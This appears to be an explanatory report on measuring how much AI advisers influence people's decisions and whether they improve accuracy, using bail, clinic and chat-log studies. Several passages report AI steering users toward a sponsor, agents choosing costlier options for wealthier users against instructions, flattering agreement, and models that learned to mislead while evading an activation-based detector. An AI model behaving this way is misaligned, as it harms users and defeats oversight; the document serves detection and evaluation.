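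The neutral adviser in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues may be a real example. In the financial scenarios, nearly as many people switched to a harmful option as to the best one, although the adviser's instructions were to serve the participants. The net gain was at least three percentage points, and larger if some who switched to a harmful option had already preferred another harmful one. The researchers suspect biases in the underlying model. Some people may also have changed their minds during ten turns of conversation regardless of what the AI wrote, and the experiment had no group without an adviser to measure this.

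High starting accuracy also limits improvement, since people who are right 96% of the time can gain at most four points. But it doesn't explain strong influence well. If each question has one right answer and accuracy doesn't fall, at most 8% of these people's decisions can have changed, with 4% going from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. If an AI changed 20% of their decisions, at least 16% would have gone from right to wrong, and accuracy would have dropped by at least 12 points. High starting accuracy can explain strong influence with little improvement only if influence means something other than a changed choice, such as a rise in confidence or a small shift in an estimate.

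Users may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants followed a model that was almost always wrong. The model gave fluent answers to questions it could not answer correctly, and it had no hidden aim. In such cases the remedy is to make mistakes easier to recognise, and changing the AI's objectives would not help.

Sometimes an assistant can't improve a decision because the options are equally good. A traveller who asks it to choose between two similar hotels at the same price loses nothing by accepting its suggestion. But if the assistant sends every guest to the same hotel, it harms the other hotel without harming any user.

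The AI may also bring benefits other than accuracy. Suppose an insurance clerk takes 20 minutes to assess a claim and is right 90% of the time. With an AI, the clerk takes five minutes and is still right 90% of the time, but on a different set of claims. The AI has changed many decisions without improving accuracy, yet customers get their answers sooner and the clerk handles four times as many claims. An evaluator who didn't record the time would miss this benefit.

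Strong influence is often desirable where an AI outperforms the people it advises. Evidence Investor reports that the model behind its fund chatbot, when asked neutrally which fund was better, was right in 99% of 1,000 runs. Investors who always followed an honest version would have gone from 64% correct to about 99%. Even those whose chatbot promoted the better fund reached only 87%, so some of them would have gained by deferring more. The same willingness to follow badly hurt investors' decisions when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Yan therefore argues that evaluations should focus on the quality of the recommendations, not on reliance by itself.

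### Telling the explanations apart

An evaluator can first ask the AI the same questions directly, with no user to persuade and no instructions from a sponsor. If the AI does no better than its users, limited ability may be enough to explain why their decisions did not improve. If it does much better alone than when it advises people, the evaluator needs another explanation.

The fund experiment illustrates this because the chatbot promoted each fund at random. Averaged over good and bad promotion, it lowered the share of correct choices by about three points, while moving people by 53 points from one side to the other. The chatbot's 99% score on neutral questions rules out incompetence, which could otherwise explain these figures.

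The most informative check is whether the errors favour one party or option. Honest mistakes may be frequent, but there is no reason to expect them to serve the same interest every time. In an invented example, a bank's assistant helps 1,000 customers choose between the bank's own savings account and a rival's. Each account is the better choice for 500 of them.

| | Even-handed assistant | Tilted assistant |
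|---|---|---|
| Bank's account is better, assistant recommends the rival's | 50 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Rival's account is better, assistant recommends the bank's | 50 of 500 | 90 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both assistants are wrong 100 times, so they are equally accurate. But the tilted one makes nine times as many errors in the bank's favour as against it. The evaluator can calculate the same ratio for people's harmful changes, which shows whether the tilt affected their decisions.

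The comparison must use error rates, because raw counts can mislead. If the bank's account were better for 900 of the 1,000 customers, an even-handed assistant with a 10% error rate would make 90 errors in the rival's favour and ten in the bank's. The raw counts would wrongly suggest a tilt towards the rival.

Lopsided errors still don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. A cancer screening tool may be designed to err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. A model may recommend a famous brand because its training data mentioned that brand more often. Human advisers can be sincerely biased too. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that some hold the same costly investments they recommend to clients.

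An evaluator can find out why an AI's influence favors one side by changing who benefits and keeping everything else the same. If the sponsor's label moves from one product to another and the recommendation moves with it, the sponsorship is the cause. To test for flattery, the evaluator can ask the same question as a user who believes the answer is yes and as a user who believes it is no, then check whether the AI's answer changes to match.

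*Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) applied this method to the user's wealth. In 325,000 runs, 13 AI agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users who made identical requests but had different personal details. Eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users without being told to. Some agents continued to do this when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend as service to the user. Without that instruction, the more expensive choices could have been reasonable guesses about what wealthy people like.

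| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI no more accurate than its users | It does no better than they do when it answers alone |
| Users cannot discriminate | They follow right and wrong advice at similar rates, and the errors favour nobody |
| Equally good options | Independent experts, unaware of the AI's preference, rate the options equally |
| Benefits in time or cost | People work faster or more cheaply at the same accuracy |
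| Training that rewards being convincing | People accept its wrong answers more often than those of an equally accurate model trained on correctness |
| Training that rewards agreement | Its answer changes when the user's stated opinion changes |
| An aim the user does not share | Errors favour one party, and the recommendation changes when that party's interest moves |

More than one of these may be true of the same AI. The direction of errors is also a poor test for the problem Wen and colleagues found. A model that has learned to sound right may make errors in every direction, so the evaluator has to look at how readily people accept its mistakes.

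Inspecting a model's internals is not yet a reliable way to detect misbehaviour. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. On a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the detector did barely better than guessing. A detector that finds deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that training produces unintentionally.

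### How often the suspicion would be right

If steering is rare, even a fairly good test will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 AI advisers, 5% of which steer their users, and flags any adviser with strong influence and little accuracy gain. The test flags 80% of the advisers that steer, or 40, but it also flags 20% of the rest, or 190, whose results have innocent explanations.

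| | Advisers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Steer their users | 50 | 40 |
| Do not steer | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms (17%) are true. A regulator who treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse 190 developers. But an alarm raises the probability of steering from 5% to 17%, so it is a good reason to investigate.

A check on the direction of errors can then narrow the list. If it flags 80% of the steering advisers and 5% of the others, it leaves 32 true alarms and about ten false ones, so roughly three in four alarms are now true. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Requiring both checks to flag an adviser also means that 18 of the 50 steering advisers are missed.

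These figures are invented. Nobody knows what share of real advisers steer, and the answer depends heavily on that share. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the first alarm would be right only 4% of the time.

### Steering that a good average hides

The alarm looks for advisers with little overall improvement, so it will miss one that helps nearly everyone and steers a few. The results of the fund experiment show how small the trace would be. Promoting the better fund raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, and promoting the worse fund lowered them by 29.3. If a chatbot promoted the better fund to 98% of customers and the worse one to the other 2%, the average gain would be:

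0.98 × 23.6 − 0.02 × 29.3 = 22.5 points

The steering has lowered the average by about one point. In a comparison of 1,000 customers with the chatbot and 1,000 without it, the margin of error would be nearly four points, so the evaluator could not detect the difference. The chatbot would look excellent to the evaluator, and it would in fact be excellent for most customers.

Steering that happens rarely can still be worth a lot to whoever benefits. The affected customers may be the richest, or the affected decisions may be the ones in which the developer has a stake. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* recommends testing models client by client rather than judging them by their average recommendations. The underlying study used hypothetical scenarios and mostly concerned wealthy investors, but this recommendation applies more widely.

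An evaluator should therefore list in advance who could gain from bad advice, and separately analyse the users and decisions they could gain from influencing. In the example, this means finding the 20 steered customers among the 1,000. Only 34% of them choose correctly, compared with 87% of the others, so the difference would be obvious even among 20 people. However, it is hard to know which 20 to look at. The evaluator can avoid this problem by creating as many test customers as necessary who differ in a single respect.

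Withholding the sensitive detail from the AI may not prevent the steering. In the tests by Mireshghallah, some agents inferred users' wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Blocking financial details removed most of the disparity, but blocking other personal details left it unchanged or, for insurance, increased it by up to 40%. The evaluator therefore needs to compare richer and poorer users even when the agent is never told how wealthy they are.

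## Estimating influence and improvement in a system already in use

Before an AI's release, an evaluator can choose the cases, the participants and the advice. Once people use it at work, their decisions affect real patients or defendants, and the organisation's records may lack what the evaluator needs. The evaluator can still estimate influence and accuracy gain by working through five steps in order:

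1. Define the decision and the outcome that will show whether it was right.
2. Log the advice, what the user saw, any judgement the user had already recorded, and the final decision.
3. Create a comparison with decisions made without the advice.
4. Obtain the ground truth.
5. Estimate influence and accuracy gain from the same cases.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that followed most of these steps. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, added a program called AI Consult to its medical records software. The program sends a clinician's notes to a language model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal, which means a serious problem, but they don't have to change their decision.

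### Defining and recording the decision

Campagner and colleagues, borrowing a term from Coiera, describe an information value chain that starts with the AI's output. The output may change a decision, the decision may change what someone does, and the action may change the outcome. A tool can improve decisions without improving outcomes, so the evaluator should choose a measure for each before seeing any data. In a clinic, the measures might be whether the diagnosis was appropriate and whether the patient had recovered two weeks later.

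The log needs to record what the user saw and when, because advice can arrive too late to affect the decision. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that AI Consult slowed down when many people used it at once, so they rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. An analyst with a log of only the alerts would have counted all of these clinicians as advised.

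Penda stored the notes that the model received, the signal it returned and the final record. If the notes already contain a diagnosis or treatment plan, they can serve as the clinician's initial decision without any extra work. But a clinician who expects the AI to check the notes may write them less carefully than usual.

Penda and OpenAI had 108 physicians review a random sample of 5,666 visits to establish ground truth. The reviewers didn't know which clinicians had the AI, or even that the study was about an AI. Reviewing a sample takes much less work than reviewing every visit, and choosing it at random keeps it representative. The study also used follow-up calls, but only about 39% of patients in each group responded. The equal response rates are reassuring for the comparison between groups, although patients who answer the phone may differ from those who don't.

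To estimate both influence and improvement, the evaluator should compare everyone assigned to have the AI, including those who ignored it, with everyone assigned to work without it. If doctors consult an AI mainly on difficult cases, comparing those cases with the rest will make the AI look harmful.

### Four ways to create the comparison

| Comparison | Feasible when | Ethical when |
|---|---|---|
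| Random holdout | The organisation can switch off the advice for some cases or workers | Nobody yet knows whether the AI helps, and people without it still get the usual standard of service |
| Staggered introduction | Several sites or teams have yet to start | The organisation cannot start everywhere at once, or a short delay does little harm |
| Random prompts to consult the AI | Everyone has access but can choose whether to use it | Almost always, because nobody loses access |
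| Cases with known answers mixed into normal work | Workers handle files or images that can pass as ordinary ones | Staff know that test cases occur, and nobody can act on the results |

A random holdout gives the most direct estimate, for the reasons given earlier. It can have an end date, since an indefinite holdout would be harder to defend once the evidence showed a clear benefit. Dane County in Wisconsin withheld a risk score from half of its eligible bail hearings for two and a half years. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would then receive a score.

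In its 2025 rollout, Penda randomized by clinician instead of by patient, giving AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. An ethics committee required no consent beyond Penda's usual patient form, because the study didn't change the care patients would otherwise have received and used only routine data. Patients sometimes saw clinicians from both groups, usually at a change of shift, and the researchers excluded 1,166 such visits.

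In a staggered introduction, sites start using the AI at different times, ideally in random order. Suppose the share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 78% at clinics that have just received an AI, and from 71% to 74% over the same months at clinics still waiting for it. The estimated accuracy gain is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Subtracting the rise at the waiting clinics removes the effect of anything shared by both groups, such as the end of the flu season. The estimate will be misleading if managers start with the clinics that were already improving fastest, and there is no comparison group once every clinic has the AI.

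Random prompts are useful when an organisation can't take the AI away. Suppose doctors consult it in 60% of cases when a message suggests doing so and in 40% when no message appears, and that they are right in 72% and 70% of cases. The prompt led to consultation in an extra 20% of cases and raised accuracy by two points, so the gain in those cases was:

(72% − 70%) / (60% − 40%) = 10 percentage points

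The same division works for influence. It assumes that the prompt affects decisions only by getting people to consult the AI, and that it never discourages anyone from doing so. A prompt that also makes doctors reconsider their decisions would break the first assumption. The result covers only cases where the prompt changed whether the doctor consulted the AI, so it is weak evidence about doctors who always or never consult it.

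Evaluators can check whether decisions are correct by using cases with known answers. For example, a hospital could put old scans with a confirmed diagnosis into a radiologist's queue and randomly show or withhold the AI's advice on each. It would have to remove the resulting reports before they reached a patient's file. The method is unsuitable when the patient is in the room, and it covers only the kinds of case that the evaluator includes.

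### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. In Dane County, a judge (strictly, a court commissioner) decides whether an arrested person can go free on a promise to return, known as a signature bond, or must first deposit cash bail. If the judge grants a signature bond, the court learns whether the person returned and whether they reoffended. But if the judge requires bail, nobody can learn what the person would have done with a signature bond, including whether someone who stayed in jail would have reoffended.

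When a decision determines whether its outcome is ever known, researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Banks, for example, never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. Judging an AI only on cases with known outcomes can be misleading, because the AI may have changed which cases those are.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues count a judge's decision as wrong if it grants a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or requires bail from someone who would have behaved without it. The court can count the first kind of mistake but not the second. Showing the judge a risk score in randomly chosen hearings still lets researchers measure how the score changes both kinds of mistake.

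In an invented example, the court holds 1,000 hearings with the score and 1,000 without it.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, person behaves | 600 | 605 |
| Signature bond, person misbehaves | 150 | 135 |
| Cash bail, behaviour without bail unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because the hearings were randomised, the number of people who would behave on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to five more of these people, so the judge must have required bail unnecessarily from five fewer. In general:

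change in unnecessary bail = well-behaved people on signature bonds without the score − well-behaved people on signature bonds with the score

Here that is 600 − 605 = −5. Mistaken signature bonds also fell by 15, so the judge made 20 fewer mistakes and accuracy rose by two percentage points.

The actual error rates remain unknown. Without the score, anywhere from five to all 250 of the bail decisions could have been unnecessary, so the judge could have been wrong in 15.5% to 40% of hearings. Wherever the true rate falls in that range, the error rate with the score is two percentage points lower.

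The method depends on four assumptions:

- Chance decides which hearings get the score, at least among similar cases.
- Every type of case has some chance of being in either group.
- The score affects a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result.
- The score in one hearing does not affect decisions in others. To make this more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests.

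The method also evaluates a decision only by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. It counts cash bail as correct for someone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if that person would also reoffend on cash bail. Accounting for what the person would do under each decision requires stronger assumptions.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder because the score never decided a hearing by itself. Their results can differ only in hearings where they disagree. In 9.4% of the real hearings without the score, the judge required bail although the tool would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody can know which was right. In another 20.7%, the judge granted a signature bond although the tool would have recommended bail, so the outcome is on record. The researchers can calculate only the best and worst possible results for the score. This range narrows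 as the judge and the tool agree more often.

### Decisions and accuracy in the bail trial

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and nine factors from their criminal history. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

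| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges used cash bail more when the tool recommended it and less when it did not. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the score's influence can't be judged from the overall use of cash bail, which hardly changed. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. On this estimate, the score changed at least 5.6% of decisions, and more if it also moved some away from the tool's recommendation.

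The researchers found that the score had a modest influence on the judge's decisions but no significant effect on the error rate for any of the three risks. Even showing the score only where it seemed most useful would have reduced errors about new crimes by just one percentage point.

The tool did worse by itself. It recommended bail more often than the judge required it, and it made significantly more mistakes about violent crime, even on the assumptions most favourable to it. Very few people committed a violent crime, so most of its extra recommendations of bail were unnecessary by that standard. The researchers also gave the same information about each person to Llama 3, a language model that was not part of the trial, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model, but the test shows that researchers can use data from one trial to evaluate later AIs.

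The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% were given signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Bail of up to $500 was required of 30% when the score was available and 19% when it was not. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, so their arguments may have caused some of the difference.

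The rate of new crime was almost the same in both groups, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ detectably either. Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The score may have distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, since people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail itself may also have little effect, because they estimate that only about 5% of people behave differently depending on whether they have to pay it.

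If bail affects so few people, crime rates are a poor test of whether the score improved decisions. Suppose the score changes 13% of decisions in a group, and 5% of the people in those cases respond to bail. Then at most 0.65% of the group will behave differently, even if every change is a good one. The error rate is a better test because it measures whether judges required bail from the right people, regardless of whether bail deterred them. But the published analysis of errors used only about 40% of the trial's cases, so it could have missed a small improvement.

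These modest effects appear typical. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Decisions and patients' health in Kenyan clinics

During its rollout of AI Consult, Penda measured the tool's influence by having it check the notes of clinicians in both groups but showing the results to only one group. Penda could then compare how often visits in each group ended with what the AI judged to be a serious unresolved problem. Penda called this the "left in red" rate.

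In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. Penda's reviewers thought most of the alerts were good, so the company began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate for clinicians with the AI then fell substantially. The blinded physicians also found fewer diagnosis and treatment errors in these clinicians' visits. The results reflect the combined effect of the AI and the coaching, so a clinic that installed the software without coaching might see less change. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

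Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients' health in a separate trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits.

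| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Classified as at risk of diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

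An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with the AI. For example, if 80% of diagnoses were appropriate without it, a ratio of 1.74 would mean about 87% were appropriate with it. The higher ratings suggest the tool influenced clinicians' work and improved it. But the reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

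The trial found no significant effect on patients' health. Adjustment changed the result from slightly more treatment failures with the AI to fewer, probably because the two groups of clinicians worked at different clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. About 98% of patients did well without the AI, so even much better decisions could have prevented few failures.

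Individual success stories are weaker evidence. A clinician told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her detect an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right, but one case cannot show how often the tool helps like this or misleads someone.

### Why override rates mislead

Organisations often track the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that users reject, because it needs no comparison group or ground truth. But without them, the rate can't measure how much the AI influences decisions or whether it improves them.

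In the bail trial, judges who saw the score made the decision it recommended in 75.5% of cases, and judges who never saw it made the recommended decision in 69.9%. Most of the agreement among judges who saw the score would therefore have happened without it.

The override rate also leaves out which advice people reject. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 70% of the time, people who rejected 30% of its advice could be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which 30% they rejected.

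Whether a high override rate is good or bad therefore depends on the advice. In Dane County, when judges overrode the tool, they often avoided requiring bail unnecessarily. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, so these clinicians probably rejected too much good advice.

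A tool's design also affects the override rate. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts for so many missing details of a patient's history that clinicians would have had to change their note-keeping drastically to act on them all. Penda relaxed the threshold, which would lower the override rate even if clinicians treated every remaining alert as before. A simple count also includes unread alerts as rejections.

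An override rate is even less informative when an organisation rewards staff for keeping it low. The AI calculates Penda's "left in red" rate from the clinician's notes, so a clinician who wants a better ranking could clear an alert by rewording the notes without changing the treatment. Any organisation that sets such targets needs an independent check, like the one Penda's physicians provided.

### What chat logs alone can show

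Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations but usually don't know what users decided afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that summarises conversations without exposing individual users.

They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

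| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had acted on or adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that did not fit their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | below 1% |

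Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, at about 0.076%, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The figures are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level matters when severe cases are so rare. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in 20 of them as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%.

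Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, perhaps because some of them had expressed regret. A company that relied on ratings could therefore miss cases where users never realised they had been misled.

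None of these figures measures influence, because the logs don't show what users would have believed or done without Claude. Conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs through Claude's flattering agreement with what they already thought. Someone who arrives convinced that colleagues are spying on them may leave just as convinced, but might have felt the same after talking to a friend or to nobody. Claude's agreement could still be harmful in such a case.

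The logs also leave out most of what happens after a conversation. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user changed their mind in a later one. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. The researchers therefore think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low. But some users who reported acting on Claude's advice might have done the same thing without it, so the harm Claude caused could also be lower than the estimates.

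Public reports of AI failures have a similar weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to classify 1,339 incidents in a public database and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI spread. But the database doesn't count the times when relying on AI went well, so it can't show whether people have become more likely to rely on it too much.

Logs are still useful for deciding where to run an experiment. The high rate for conversations about relationships, for example, is a reason to start there rather than with software. Logs can also show a user stating a plan, hearing an objection from the AI and then announcing a different plan. This is stronger evidence of influence than agreement alone, although the user might have reconsidered anyway.

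Adding a random comparison would make the same logs much more informative. In the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, especially around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether the new models caused the rise, because the users giving ratings may also have changed. If a company gave a new model to a random half of its users for a month, it could compare the two halves. It could also ask both groups what they had decided, to measure the effect on decisions.

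## Setting alarm limits and checking that a remedy works

Once an organisation has estimated an AI's influence and accuracy gain, it has to decide whether to keep the AI, change it or switch it off. It should set the limits for that decision before seeing the results. It also has to allow for chance, because both estimates would differ slightly on another set of cases.

### Margins of error and sample sizes

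The invented assistants X and Y each changed 200 of 1,000 decisions, but X raised accuracy by 14 points and Y by one. For influence, the 95% margin of error is the usual one for a proportion, where N is the number of decisions:

margin for influence = 1.96 × √(influence × (1 − influence) / N)

For both assistants this gives 20%, plus or minus 2.5 points. The accuracy gain compares the same decisions before and after advice, so its margin depends on how many of them changed:

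margin for gain = 1.96 × √((influence − gain²) / N)

With the percentages written as fractions, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points for X and 2.8 for Y, so X's gain is between about 11 and 17 points, and Y's is between −1.8 and 3.8. If some changes go from one wrong answer to another, the evaluator leaves them out when calculating influence for this formula.

Y's interval includes both zero and a gain of three points, so we cannot tell from these data whether Y helps. If Y raised accuracy by three points, a test of this size would detect the gain only about 57% of the time.

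Comparing separate groups with and without the AI takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size d from a starting accuracy p, the evaluator needs roughly:

decisions per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a rise from 70% to 73% would take about 3,700 decisions in each group. A before-and-after test in which 20% of decisions change would need about 1,700 in total, but correcting for changes people would make anyway requires a second group.

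These formulas assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) planned for a correlation of 0.20 between answers from the same person. Each of their 192 participants answered eight questions, and the standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.4. At that correlation, their 1,536 answers carry about as much information as 640 independent ones.

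### A chart of influence against accuracy gain

The evaluator can plot influence on the horizontal axis and accuracy gain on the vertical axis, with error bars for both. Every result falls inside a wedge, because accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than the share of decisions that changed. A result's orientation is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. X and Y have the same influence, so they lie on the same vertical line, with X near the top of the wedge and Y near the middle.

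Schoeffer and colleagues offer a free tool that draws a similar chart, with the share of advice people follow on one axis and their final accuracy on the other. As explained earlier, that share does not measure influence.

The alarm limits are two lines on the chart. One marks the influence above which the organisation wants evidence of a benefit, and the other marks the smallest gain worth having. With limits of 10% and three points, the rules could be:

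| Position of the 95% intervals | Response |
|---|---|
| Gain entirely below zero | Restrict use immediately, then investigate |
| Influence entirely above 10%, gain entirely below 3 points | Raise the alarm |
| Influence entirely above 10%, gain on both sides of 3 points | Collect more data |
| Influence entirely below 10%, gain entirely below 3 points | Ask whether the AI is worth its cost |
| Gain entirely above 3 points | Keep the AI and continue checking |

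X passes, while Y needs more data. If Y produced the same results over 4,000 decisions, its gain would be between −0.4 and 2.4 points, and the alarm would sound.

The right limits depend on what the AI is for. If it is meant to save time, the organisation might require only that accuracy does not fall by more than one point. If a harmful change can kill someone, the organisation should add a separate limit for harmful changes. These make up 3% of decisions with X and 9.5% with Y.

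### Repeated checks, subgroups and rare cases

An organisation that keeps checking will eventually get a false alarm. If an AI's true gain is exactly three points, the whole interval will fall below three points by chance in 2.5% of checks. Over 12 monthly checks on new data, the probability of at least one false alarm is 26%.

The simplest correction divides the 2.5% by the number of checks. For 12 checks, this makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide, so the evaluator needs about twice as much data for the same precision. The Holm–Bonferroni method needs less data. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. After this correction, a rise in accuracy from 52% to 63% in one of their experiments was no longer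 statistically significant.

Subgroups create the same problem. A hospital that examines 20 departments separately has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the true gain in every department is exactly at the limit. Each department also has fewer cases. With 50 decisions and Y's level of influence, the margin of error for the gain is about 12 points. The evaluator should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance and treat findings in any others as suggestions for a further test.

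Averages are of little use for rare, high-stakes cases. If an evaluator sees no harmful changes in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 cases without a harmful change, the rate could still be 3%, and it takes about 3,000 such cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Most hospitals don't see that many cases of a rare emergency, so they need simulated ones. In live use, a single harmful change in a rare, high-stakes case should trigger a review.

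### What to do after an alarm

The order of the response matters, because a new interface will not repair bad data or bad advice.

1. Check the data and the quality of the advice. A logging fault or a change in how reviewers judge cases can imitate a loss of accuracy. If the AI alone has become less accurate, the developer should fix that first.
2. Test whether the errors favour one party or option, as described earlier.
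3. Restrict the AI to the types of case where it has shown a benefit.
4. Change how it presents advice, if people are following the wrong advice or ignoring the right advice.
5. Measure influence and accuracy gain again on new cases.

Restricting the AI's advice comes before redesigning the interface because it limits the harm while the evaluator tests a better design. It can also change how people treat the advice that remains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or sometimes withheld advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while the others tended to accept less.

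The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same, so better advice cannot explain the difference. They suggest that experts found it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own view. But all the advice was sound, so the experiment cannot show whether selective advice would also make experts accept more mistaken advice.

### How a remedy can remove the benefit

A good remedy prevents harmful changes and keeps helpful ones. A general warning may reduce both, for example by halving how often people change their minds, whether the advice is right or wrong. A better remedy might cut Y's harmful changes from 95 to 60 and keep all 105 helpful ones.

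| | Influence | Accuracy gain | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X now | 20% | 14 points | 0.70 |
| X with the general warning | 10% | 7 points | 0.70 |
| Y now | 20% | 1 point | 0.05 |
| Y with the general warning | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.05 |
| Y with the better remedy | 16.5% | 4.5 points | 0.27 |

With the warning, X's users make seven fewer correct decisions in every 100. The warning would still look like a success in a test with only wrong advice, because it halves X's harmful changes. On the chart, the warning moves each assistant straight towards the origin, while the better remedy moves Y upwards.

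*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, others saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and others saw reasoning that left out the final answer.

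On the admission questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people reject more of the wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and it did so on the admission questions but not on the bean task. None of the three detectably changed final accuracy on either task. The researchers warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

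### Making people commit or give reasons

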